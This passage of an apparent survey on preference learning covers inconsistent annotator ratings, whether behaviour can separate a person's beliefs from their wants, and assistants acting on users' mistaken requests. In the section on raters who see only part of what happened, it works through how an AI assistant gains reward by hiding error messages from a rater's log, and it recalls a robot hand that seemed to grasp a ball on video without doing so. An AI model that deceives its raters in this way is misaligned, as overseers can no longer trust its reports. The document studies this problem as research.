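One proposal includes four tests of whether a person's answers are consistent. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of its options, or check whether the person's answers to different items about the same value fit together. Under this proposal, two ratings on a 100-point scale are inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points.

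The first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot responses. Of the 683 pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, 136 (20%) had inconsistent ratings. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses, and people may reasonably give different scores to different responses. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the set to 44 pairs in which the prompt, the response and the chatbot were the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

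One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because nobody could have much of an opinion about such a greeting. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

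These labels depend on the researchers' reading of the content. Nobody asked the annotators why their scores had changed, and a greeting may seem better or worse depending on the rest of the conversation. The 44 pairs also include only cases where the scores differed, so the 57% figure for non-attitudes can't be applied to all ratings.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it that they considered equivalent. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100, the maximum harm score, and rated a reworded version 0. Most ratings changed little with the wording, though. Ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

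Even some of the large differences may be reasonable. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second asks for detailed steps. The study counts these as equivalent, but a careful annotator might not. One researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and the analysis of wording used only seven pairs, four of which had prompts that differed in severity.

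Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which they offer as evidence against putting all of this down to noise or inattention. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth using, but they object that an average can hide the cause. A traveller who always chooses the nonstop flight when it is listed first, and half the time when it is listed second, also chooses it 75% of the time overall. A model trained on those choices would partly learn the effect of list order.

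They then estimated how inconsistency affects safety labels. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated harm 13 points higher on average, so the errors would not simply cancel out.

But this analysis measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. It did not use repeated or reworded items. Suppose someone rates five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from trivial to serious, and their other ratings are equally spread out. Their privacy ratings would count as no more consistent than their ratings of random sets of prompts, even if they would give the same five scores next week.

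The "inconsistent" annotators may therefore include people who draw finer distinctions. Removing them leaves a stricter group, which would change some verdicts even if everyone's preferences were stable. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, keeping only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody has yet shown whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

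Both datasets also use ratings on a scale, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons. Loomes and Pogrebna's results suggest that comparisons are more stable than scores, though their participants were comparing bets. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They worry about vague or value-laden judgements, which matter most when developers decide what a model should refuse to do.

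### Repeating, deliberating or changing the target

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. For more important datasets, they also recommend rewording 10% to 15% of items and offering an "unsure" option. These checks won't detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

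A small number of repeated items also can't distinguish weak preferences from none. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 15 to 20 items per person. Someone who chooses their preferred option 75% of the time on every item should give the same answer on about 12 or 13 of 20 repeats, compared with 10 for someone who answers at random. But someone answering at random will match on 13 or more about 13% of the time. The method is better suited to judging a whole dataset, or finding items that many people answer inconsistently, than to deciding whether one person has a preference.

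Payne, Bettman and Schkade argued in 1999 that if people must construct their preferences, researchers should help them do it well, and proposed a "building code" for this. Interviewers should make sure that people consider the main consequences and face the trade-offs before they answer. Wu similarly suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose. A travel assistant could mention the layover, the arrival time and the refund rules before asking which flight the traveller wants.

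Deliberation can also lead people to make worse choices. Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 1993 that students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less satisfied with it weeks later than students who just chose. People may give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. The interviewer also has to decide which considerations to raise, which gives them some influence over the result. Plott's and Simonson's arguments support practice and trial instead, but this works better for choosing a pillow than for deciding on surgery.

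*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes giving up preferences as the target for general assistants. On its account, people form preferences by judging options by several values and weighing those values against each other where they can. Sometimes the weighing fails, as when someone must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom. A good assistant would help that person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better.

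For a narrow task such as travel planning, the paper accepts an ordinary reward function, because people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. It argues that general assistants should instead follow standards for a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. According to the paper, RLHF already works partly this way, since annotators judge whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it.

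But that change doesn't avoid the problem of unstable answers. The person who rated two versions of the reactor request 100 and 0 was applying a standard of harm rather than expressing a personal taste. And the assistant would still have to learn what each user wants in order to help them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep preferences in view but treat them as something that an AI system helps to form. They describe people as having several layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values, all of which can change through contact with the system. Even asking a question is an intervention. They would let an assistant try to improve a person's well-being only within five limits:

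- It should not set the person's immediate wants against their deeper values.
- The person should still approve of the result later.
- It should not change their preferences too much or too quickly.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The second limit is weak without the third, because an assistant could win someone's later approval by changing what they want. Kanwal and Tran therefore measure influence against a baseline:

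total influence = the sum over time of d(expected preferences with the assistant, expected preferences under the baseline)

where d is some measure of the distance between two sets of preferences. The assistant must keep both this total and the change at each step below chosen limits.

Their proposal includes no experiments, and it does not specify how to measure the distance, where to set the limits or which baseline to use. For a travel assistant, the baseline might be a plain list of flights sorted by price. But such a list also influences preferences, since it leads travellers to compare fares first.

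## Whether behaviour can tell a person's beliefs from their wants

A person can have a perfectly settled preference without revealing it in anything they do. Suppose someone walks past a café every morning without going in. They may dislike coffee, or they may like it but think the café is closed at that hour. An observer gives these explanations prior probabilities of 60% and 40%, and expects either kind of person to walk past on 95% of mornings. Bayes' rule then gives

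P(dislikes coffee | walks past) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.6

The probability is still 60%, and a hundred more mornings wouldn't change it. But an assistant needs to know which explanation is right, because telling this person that the café is open would help only if they like coffee.

The difficulty is identifiability, which means whether the data, however plentiful, can single out one explanation. The student who walked past the Korean food truck revealed both a belief and a want. But the observer considered only four combinations of belief and want, just one of which gave the student a good reason to walk on, and assumed that the student acted sensibly apart from random slips.

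### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without assuming that people act sensibly. Their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more watching can't help. The observer must split this behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the person's wants into actions and includes their reasoning, biases and false beliefs.

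Every reward function fits, because the observer can pair it with a planner that ignores wants and simply produces the observed behaviour. For the person outside the café, all of these pairs fit:

| What the person wants | How they turn wants into actions |
|---|---|
| Coffee | Sensibly, but they think the café is closed |
| Nothing at all | They walk past whatever they want |
| To walk past the café | They always do what they want most |
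| Not to walk past the café | They always do what they want least |

An assistant that can't rule out any reward function has no safe course of action, because whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible in that environment.

Scientists who face too many explanations usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of each pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

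1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short instruction. Any pair that fits can therefore serve, with that instruction added, as a program for the person's behaviour. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
2. Another short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the person does", turns a description of the behaviour into one of the absurd pairs in the last three rows. So these pairs are not much longer than that description.
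3. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

For example, suppose the shortest description of the behaviour is 10,000 characters long and each extra instruction adds 50. Then no pair can be shorter than 9,950 characters, and the absurd pairs are at most 10,050 characters long. A simple theory of human wants and biases would not change this, because it would also shorten the description of the behaviour, and the absurd pairs could reuse that shorter description.

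An observer who favours the simplest explanation of behaviour also can't tell a person's wants from their exact opposite. If the observer reverses both the reward function and the planner, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program describing them hardly gets longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair also has to specify which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could always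 design a language in which the right answer is a single character.

People work out what others want all the time and often agree, and the result doesn't contradict this. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as acting sensibly, which no amount of observation could supply. The noisy choice model is one such assumption. It rules out the absurd planners, but an observer who relies on it has to ask what it leaves undecided and what happens if it is wrong.

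### Different rewards, same decisions

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) answers the first of these questions for several kinds of data. It shows which reward functions would produce identical data, assuming the observer has unlimited data and the correct model of how the person chooses.

If the data are the actions of someone who follows the noisy choice model, two kinds of change to the reward function leave no trace. One is potential shaping, which gives each situation a number Φ and changes the reward for every step to

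new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ is a discount for delay. Suppose the airport has a Φ of 10, everywhere else has 0, and there is no discount. The traveller then gains 10 points on reaching the airport and loses 10 on leaving it, which changes nothing about which trip is best.

The other kind of change moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the average the same. If the traveller has a 50% chance of making a connection, the observer can't tell whether the traveller values making it at 10 and missing it at −10, or doesn't care, because the average is zero in both cases.

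Comparisons can reveal more than actions. If people compare every possible stretch of behaviour, including single steps, and err exactly as the noisy choice model predicts, their answers determine the reward for everything that can happen. Error-free comparisons reveal less because they only rank the options, while the frequency of errors shows how much their rewards differ.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. An assistant that only has to choose the best action doesn't need to know the true reward function if every candidate leads to the same choice. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are good enough for this if the assistant acts in the environment it learned in.

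That condition is strict. Suppose a new timetable raises the chance of making the connection to 90%. The traveller who cares now gets an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 from taking it, and the one who doesn't care still gets zero. The 10 could have been any other number, so the old data don't limit what the connection is worth now. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the odds have changed, a reward function that depends on where an action leads can fit the old data perfectly and still give an action any average value.

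The café example has the same problem. Both explanations lead to the same prediction about what the person will do tomorrow, so an assistant that only had to predict their route could use either. But assistants are useful largely because they know things that people don't, or can do things that people can't. Once the assistant can mention the opening hours or have a coffee delivered, the best action depends on which explanation is correct.

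### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Real people don't follow the noisy choice model exactly. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even a tiny error in the assumed model can make the inferred reward almost arbitrarily wrong. In their example, an observer tries to infer a person's tastes from the number they choose between 0 and 1. Nearly everyone behaves as the observer assumes, but people with one extreme taste are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a very narrow range. The range can be so narrow that the model is still almost right overall. But when the chosen number falls in that range, it is evidence of the extreme taste, and the observer misses it.

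Nobody expects real people to deviate at exactly the points where an observer happens to look. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, which roughly says that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × (average error in the model of the person)

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems, and if c is small the limit may be too loose to be useful.

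The researchers also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. A program learned to imitate them, and the researchers tried to infer from its behaviour where the pad was. The more closely their model of the player matched the imitator, the better their estimate. This is encouraging, but only one number in the reward was unknown. The proof also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best once the observer has the right model, so it doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

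Larger errors in the model can lead to seriously wrong conclusions about what a person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and compared an observer who knew the right kind with one who treated everybody as noisily rational. Using the wrong model made the observer's inferences much worse than the irrationality itself did, and irrationality sometimes made people's wants easier to infer. One simulated person could see only four steps ahead, so they went for a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one farther off. The observer who assumed noisy rationality concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much better.

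A similar mistake arises when the observer is wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who had no real chance to judge the cheaper of two packages. A robot that doesn't know this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, according to the paper, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one available and infers the opposite of what they want. Someone who thinks the café is closed is in much the same position, because they don't consider buying coffee there.

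### Raters who see only part of what happened

RLHF depends on people's beliefs in the same way, because raters can only reward what they think a system did. In 2017, researchers used people's judgements of videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Some raters rewarded the hand for merely being in front of the ball, because on video it seemed to be grasping it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem with the example of an AI assistant that installs software. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can hide error messages from it. Suppose the rater values a failed installation at −5, a failed installation with hidden errors at −6, and no attempt at 0. If the log shows an error, the rater gives −5. If it shows nothing, and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never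 tried, the rating is

0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6

Hiding the error makes the outcome worse by 1 but improves the rating by 4.4. It remains advantageous unless the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

Raters can also be too suspicious. If they assume that a quiet log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to fill the log with details they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting showing how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Lang and colleagues also prove that if standard RLHF selects behaviour that isn't the best, that behaviour must make raters overestimate the results more than the best behaviour would, or sacrifice real value to stop them underestimating the results. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

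A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for some of this, but not always all of it. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. Suppose raters think the two cases are equally likely and give the log a 10. They may value a successful installation at 10 in both cases, or at 20 when the assistant had arranged to hide errors and 0 when it hadn't. Their ratings fit both possibilities, and under the second, the assistant should always hide errors.

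In four small tests with simulated raters, standard RLHF never learned the best behaviour, while a version given the raters' beliefs learned it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the ratings would not be enough to identify the best behaviour.

Those calculations assume that a rater assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events, which no real person does. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that raters think in terms of a few features, which for computer code might be validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. A rating is the sum of the features that the rater believes are present, each multiplied by how much the rater likes it.

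Suppose a rater misses a vulnerability in a piece of code and gives it 5 for looking valid, its only other feature. If they never notice a vulnerability in any of the examples, their ratings contain no information about how much they dislike vulnerabilities, and a system could learn to reward them without contradicting any rating. Adding an example in which the rater does notice a vulnerability solves this. If they give −3 to valid code with an obvious vulnerability, the vulnerability must have lowered their rating by 8. The system can then work out that the code they rated 5 should also have received −3.

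This correction requires the developer to know both what was in each example and what the rater noticed. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of the rater is enough if it can represent every combination of ratings and true values that the right model could. They suggest building one from the features that large AI models use internally. A more flexible rater model is more likely to include the right one, but more reward functions may then fit the ratings. Their work is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether a rater model built from a real AI model could include the right one and still narrow down the reward function.

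### Watching people in several settings

An observer can often separate beliefs from wants by watching the person in another situation. Suppose the same person passes a second café with a lit "open" sign, and that someone who likes coffee would go in 80% of the time and someone who dislikes it 5% of the time. If the person goes in, the probability that they like coffee rises from 40% to 91%. If they walk past, it falls to 12%.

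If people acted optimally, observing them under every possible set of conditions would show what they want, apart from the scale of the numbers used to represent it. Even that much observation would not be enough when a person's planner is unknown, because the absurd pairs from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument fit the person's behaviour under all conditions. The second café is informative only because the observer assumes that people believe lit signs and usually go in to get things they like. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour in many similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

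Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) supply such knowledge in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* by assuming that people act almost optimally given their own beliefs about how the world works. Their program first analyses a person's behaviour in tasks with known goals to estimate which beliefs about the effects of actions best explain it. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in other tasks. At the café, this would mean first observing the person on mornings when they have said they want coffee. If they still walk past, they probably think the café is closed.

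Knowing one goal isn't enough to infer a person's beliefs, because the program could explain anything the person does by supposing that they expect every action to take them straight to that goal. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, because one set of beliefs then has to explain the person's behaviour in all of them. The program can also start by assuming that people's beliefs are close to the truth.

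In a simulated navigation task, the program inferred accurate rewards from people with false beliefs, while a standard method that assumed their beliefs were correct failed. A method that tried to learn rewards and beliefs together did better than guessing but much worse than the program. Reddy and colleagues note that their approach also usually fails unless it knows the goals at the start.

They also tested it on 12 people playing Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. The program found that the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then worked out where each player was trying to go and adjusted the controls to take them there. The players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

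These results show that the program's account of the players was useful, but not that the players believed the game was slow. They may have understood its speed and been unable to react in time. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer wants and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot, without knowing either in advance. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for sensibly avoiding the living room. Their model assumes that the owner imagines what the robot ought to do, given what the owner wants and believes, and rates its actual behaviour by how well it matches:

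rating = (maximum rating) × (the product of the probabilities of the robot's n actions)^(1/n)

where each probability is how likely the action would be in the behaviour that the owner imagines. If the robot takes two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the rating is 60% of the maximum.

In one test, simulated raters believed that a robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. A rater who wants this robot at the top of a grid will approve when it chooses "down". A system that assumes the rater understands the commands will infer that they want it at the bottom. Gong and Zhang's method recovered the true preferences better than methods that ignored false beliefs, which could infer the opposite of what the raters wanted. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Gong and Zhang assume a particular link between wants, beliefs and ratings. If people rate robots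 in some other way, such as by how noisy the robots are, the method may wrongly attribute their ratings to their beliefs.

### Asking about the belief

It would be simpler to ask the person whether they think the café is open. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, provide evidence that such answers can help to explain people's feedback. They asked 211 people, mostly students, to help plan a route for a character called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Everyone had the same goal, but a randomly chosen half read that the ground was stable, while the others read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes.

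Participants then rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path near the edge, from 1 to 5. Next, they chose between routes, corrected routes and placed obstacles to make Elfie change course. They never saw Elfie move, so nothing they saw in the game could change their beliefs. The instructions changed how dangerous people thought the edge was, which predicted their feedback. The pattern held for all three kinds of feedback and for pictures of both grass and ice. A system that assumed everyone knew the ground was stable would have inferred that some participants preferred longer routes.

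The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions must have caused the difference in feedback. The evidence that the instructions did this by changing beliefs is weaker, because some participants may have taken the warning as a hint about which routes to choose. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a route.

The question about slipping worked because the researchers already knew which belief mattered. An observer who sees someone walk past a café might ask about its opening hours, when the person walked past because they think it takes only cash. An answer is also behaviour, so it is evidence of a belief only if people usually say what they think. The observer can check an answer by changing only that belief, as the experiment did. If the person says they thought the café was closed, learns that it is open and still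 walks past, they probably didn't want coffee.

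## Requests that rest on a mistaken belief

A request to an assistant can also rest on a mistaken belief. Suppose our traveller says "just book the cheapest hotel for now", still believing that the assistant can cancel any booking within a day, but the cheapest room is non-refundable. Even an assistant with an exact model of how the traveller weighs price against comfort would book it, and the traveller would have to keep the room or lose the money.

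Researchers disagree about what this assistant lacks. Most work on learning what people want treats the user's beliefs as unimportant once the assistant knows what the user wants, because it can then use its own, better knowledge to provide it. On this view, the assistant just hasn't learned that the traveller also wants to keep their options open. Other researchers reply that the assistant can't learn this from the request without knowing what the traveller thinks the assistant can do, because "for now" makes sense only from someone who expects to be able to cancel.

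### A plan the robot cannot follow

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argue that everything users tell a machine reflects their beliefs about the machine, so it has to interpret what they say in light of those beliefs. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's quickest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones left at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wants good tea and hasn't said so, but does describe a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder, puts it by the cupboard, climbs up, takes the good leaves and makes the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

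A robot that treated this plan as a set of orders would have to give up, and one that ignored it would use the poor leaves. But the plan still shows which tea the user wanted. If the robot knows what the user believes about it, it can simulate the plan as the user imagines it and look at the result. There is tea, made with water and good leaves, and the robot has used a ladder. The user's real goal must be somewhere in that result, so

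stated goal ⊆ real goal ⊆ result the user imagines

where ⊆ means "is contained in".

Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if the robot has at least one plan that achieves everything the user asked for but not everything they want. "A cup of tea" is misaligned here because the robot can make it with poor leaves. In a kitchen with only good leaves, the same stated goal might be fine.

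The robot asks about one fact at a time, and only if it can't achieve the whole imagined result. The user could easily answer "Would you mind if I made the tea without water?" Asking "Is that all you want?" would not help much, because the user can't imagine making tea without water and so would never think to mention it. The robot stops asking when it finds a plan that achieves everything the user has confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about, or when the user confirms something it can't do. This rule is cautious because anything the user hasn't ruled out stays in the goal. In the tea example, the robot can achieve everything except using the ladder, so it only needs to learn that the ladder doesn't matter.

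To decide what to ask about, the robot estimates how likely each fact is to be part of the goal:

P(fact is wanted) ∝ exp(−β × |length of the user's plan − length of the shortest plan that adds this fact|)

Here, "the shortest plan" means the shortest one the user thinks would achieve both the stated goal and the fact. Say the user's plan has five steps, but they think the robot could make some kind of tea in two. If β is 1, good leaves get a weight of 1, because wanting them explains all five steps. Water gets a weight of about 0.05, because the two-step plan uses it too. Wanting the robot to use the ladder would explain the extra steps equally well, so the robot can't rule that out without asking. When ordering its questions, the robot also considers how much each answer would help settle whether it can achieve the goal.

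One question would have been enough for the tea, but over ten runs the program asked an average of 4.2 and a maximum of eight. If there were eight candidate facts, asking about them in random order would take an average of 4.5 questions to reach the ladder.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the program on 25 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels. They simulated a mistaken user by deleting one condition from each goal and removing some preconditions and effects from the robot's actions. In 13 problems the program asked nothing, because the robot could achieve everything the user imagined. In the other 12 it asked between 2.6 and 29.3 questions on average. It saved few questions in the block-stacking problems, where it asked about more than 80% of the candidates. They compared the program only with asking about every candidate, so the test doesn't show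 that the formula picks better questions than chance.

They describe existing elicitation methods as "fundamentally incompatible" with this setting because none of them can use information that people give under false beliefs about the system. They count preference elicitation, knowledge tracing and the plan questions of Grover and colleagues among these methods. The claim is fair for methods that take answers at face value, but too strong for the whole field. Reddy and colleagues had already inferred what people wanted from their actions when they misjudged how a game worked, and Gong and Zhang had done so from ratings. Goal alignment also assumes that the robot knows the user's beliefs from the start, and plan questions are one way to learn those beliefs.

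In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that needs less information. It needs only a set of possible versions of the user's beliefs, and the user doesn't have to describe a plan. In their example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a plan to get to an art museum. The tourist thinks every route crosses the river and passes through the city centre, so they would never ask for either, even if they were looking forward to both. Tulli and colleagues call such unavoidable places bottlenecks. Their robot collects the bottlenecks from every version of the user's beliefs and looks for a route that includes them all. If there isn't one, it asks whether the user wants to visit particular bottlenecks, choosing its questions to minimise the expected cost of asking.

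### Two switches

Designers often give a machine a reward function instead of a goal, expecting that maximising it will produce the behaviour they want. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, propose that the machine should try to meet these expectations instead of maximising the reward. They define an expectation as a limit on how often the machine visits certain states, with later visits counting for less. "Never enter the nursery" requires a frequency of zero for the nursery, and "go to the kitchen" requires one above zero for the kitchen. A reward function is misspecified if maximising it would meet the expectations in the world as the designer imagines it, but at least one way of maximising it in the machine's real environment would not.

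Their first theorem is that sometimes no reward function is right in both the supervisor's model and the machine's. Suppose a machine can press one of two switches. The right switch leads to a safe state and the left one to an unsafe state, but the supervisor believes the opposite. The supervisor will accept only a reward function that gives the most reward for pressing the left switch, which takes the machine to the unsafe state. A reward function that led the machine to the safe state would look like a mistake to the supervisor. The supervisor's expectation, to reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one, is still right in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that a machine can't solve this problem by looking for the supervisor's one true reward function.

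The example works only because the reward is for pressing a switch. In this setup the machine earns rewards only for actions, and it can't act after it reaches an end state. If the supervisor could give it a point for being in the safe state, the same reward function would work whichever switch led there. So the theorem is a good argument against rewarding the means people have in mind, but a weaker one against describing what they want as a reward. An assistant that already knew which outcomes the traveller wanted could act well without knowing their beliefs. Otherwise, it needs those beliefs to work out the outcomes from what the traveller says.

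Mechergui and Sreedharan also designed a three-step algorithm for expectations about which states the machine should visit and which it should avoid. The algorithm assumes that the machine has access to the supervisor's beliefs and that the supervisor expects the machine to maximise the reward.

1. Working in the supervisor's model, the machine finds all the behaviour that earns the maximum reward. If any of it visits a state, the supervisor can't object to that state, so only states that none of it visits might be forbidden. Only states that all of it visits might be required.
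2. Working in its own model, the machine looks for behaviour that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possibly required one.
3. If it can't do this, it asks about a state that causes trouble, such as "Do I need to avoid this?", and tries again.

The machine does these calculations with linear programs, in which a computer maximises a weighted sum within limits that are themselves weighted sums. The unknowns are the numbers x(s, a), which measure how often the machine takes action a in state s. The total reward is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a). To test a state in the first step, the program holds this total at its maximum and checks whether the machine could still visit the state, or still avoid it. In the second step, the program minimises

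the sum of d(s) over all possibly forbidden or required states

where d(s) is the number of visits to a forbidden state, or the shortfall in visits to a required one. If the minimum is zero, the machine has nothing to ask. The published version requires only "at least zero" visits to a required state, which any behaviour satisfies, so a working program would need a small positive number instead.

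In tests on small grid worlds, from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12 squares, the algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions and took less than four minutes. An earlier method based on minimax regret solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as a clue to the true one, took less than a second but violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations.

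That comparison mostly shows the value of asking, because the simplified method couldn't ask questions. A proof guarantees that the new algorithm commits no violations, but the proof assumes an accurate model of the supervisor's beliefs. The tests also attached rewards to states, so they did not include a case like the two switches. The algorithm can also be too cautious. It avoids any square that the supervisor's best routes never cross, even if crossing it would be quicker and the supervisor wouldn't mind.

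### Mistaken requests to coding assistants

All of these users were simulated. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, looked at how often real requests go wrong. They took a random sample of 100 sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents, and experienced software engineers judged whether each user's instruction was enough to complete the task. It was complete and correct in 53 sessions, incomplete in 24, incorrect in 14 and both in 9. In the 47 flawed sessions, following the instruction literally would never have finished the job. The engineers thought that 25 of the flawed instructions arose because the user saw only part of the project, and 17 because of the user's preferences or past experience. They also recorded how the agents responded:

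| What the agent did | Share of the 47 sessions |
|---|---|
| Followed the instruction literally | 46.8% |
| Asked for clarification but kept the user's mistaken framing | 34.0% |
| Noticed the problem and adapted | 19.1% |

The last row represents only nine sessions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. The sample also left out sessions of eight turns or fewer. Easy requests probably end sooner, so 47% may be too high for coding requests in general. Only 23 of the sessions involved an instruction with something wrong in it; the other 24 flawed instructions just left something out.

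Even so, 23 in 100 is a lot for a kind of request that some tests exclude. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested whether language models can work out what a partner means by an unclear instruction. They included incomplete and ambiguous instructions but excluded those with false information, which they considered less typical of cooperation. But the coding sessions suggest that people often give mistaken instructions while cooperating in good faith.

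Ruan and colleagues built a test of 390 items in which every request rests on a false belief. In one example, a program fails with a missing-package error, and the user asks the assistant to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it won't help.

The facts of each case and a profile of the user came from existing datasets on software, education, culture and personal preferences. A language model generated the user's false belief, what they had seen and what they asked for, along with ten turns of earlier attempts. Another model scored the items, and the researchers had the weak ones rewritten or dropped. People who rated the finished items mostly found them coherent. A model graded the answers using a model-written checklist for each item. Its grades matched those of human graders on 83% to 87%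 of a sample.

Some prompts just asked for a solution. Others told the model to infer the user's belief and background first, then use them in its solution. The added instruction raised the average solution score of all six models tested, by 2 to 13 points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, rising from 24 to 37. Telling the same model to reason step by step, without mentioning beliefs, raised its score only to 26. Evidence about what the user has tried seems to matter more than the instruction to think about beliefs, since showing the model the user's ten earlier attempts raised its score from 37 to 68.

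In one item, a cook who is used to instant soup bases tries to make hot pot broth by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water. InternLM, a weaker model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 gave a good answer, explaining that the paste is for a dipping sauce and that the broth needs something else.

Because every item contains a false belief, a model that always suspects a mistake has an advantage. The test can't measure how often the same prompt would lead a model to "correct" a request that was fine.

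### When the assistant is wrong about the user

An assistant that overrides requests may be wrong about what the user believes. The traveller may know that the room is non-refundable and not care, because the trip is certain. If the assistant books a more expensive refundable room, the traveller pays more because the assistant misjudged what they believed. A single request often fits several combinations of beliefs and wants, just as walking past the café did. Ruan and colleagues provide some evidence that getting the user's beliefs wrong does harm. When they gave models the belief and profile of a user from a different item, the solutions got worse on average for every model they tested.

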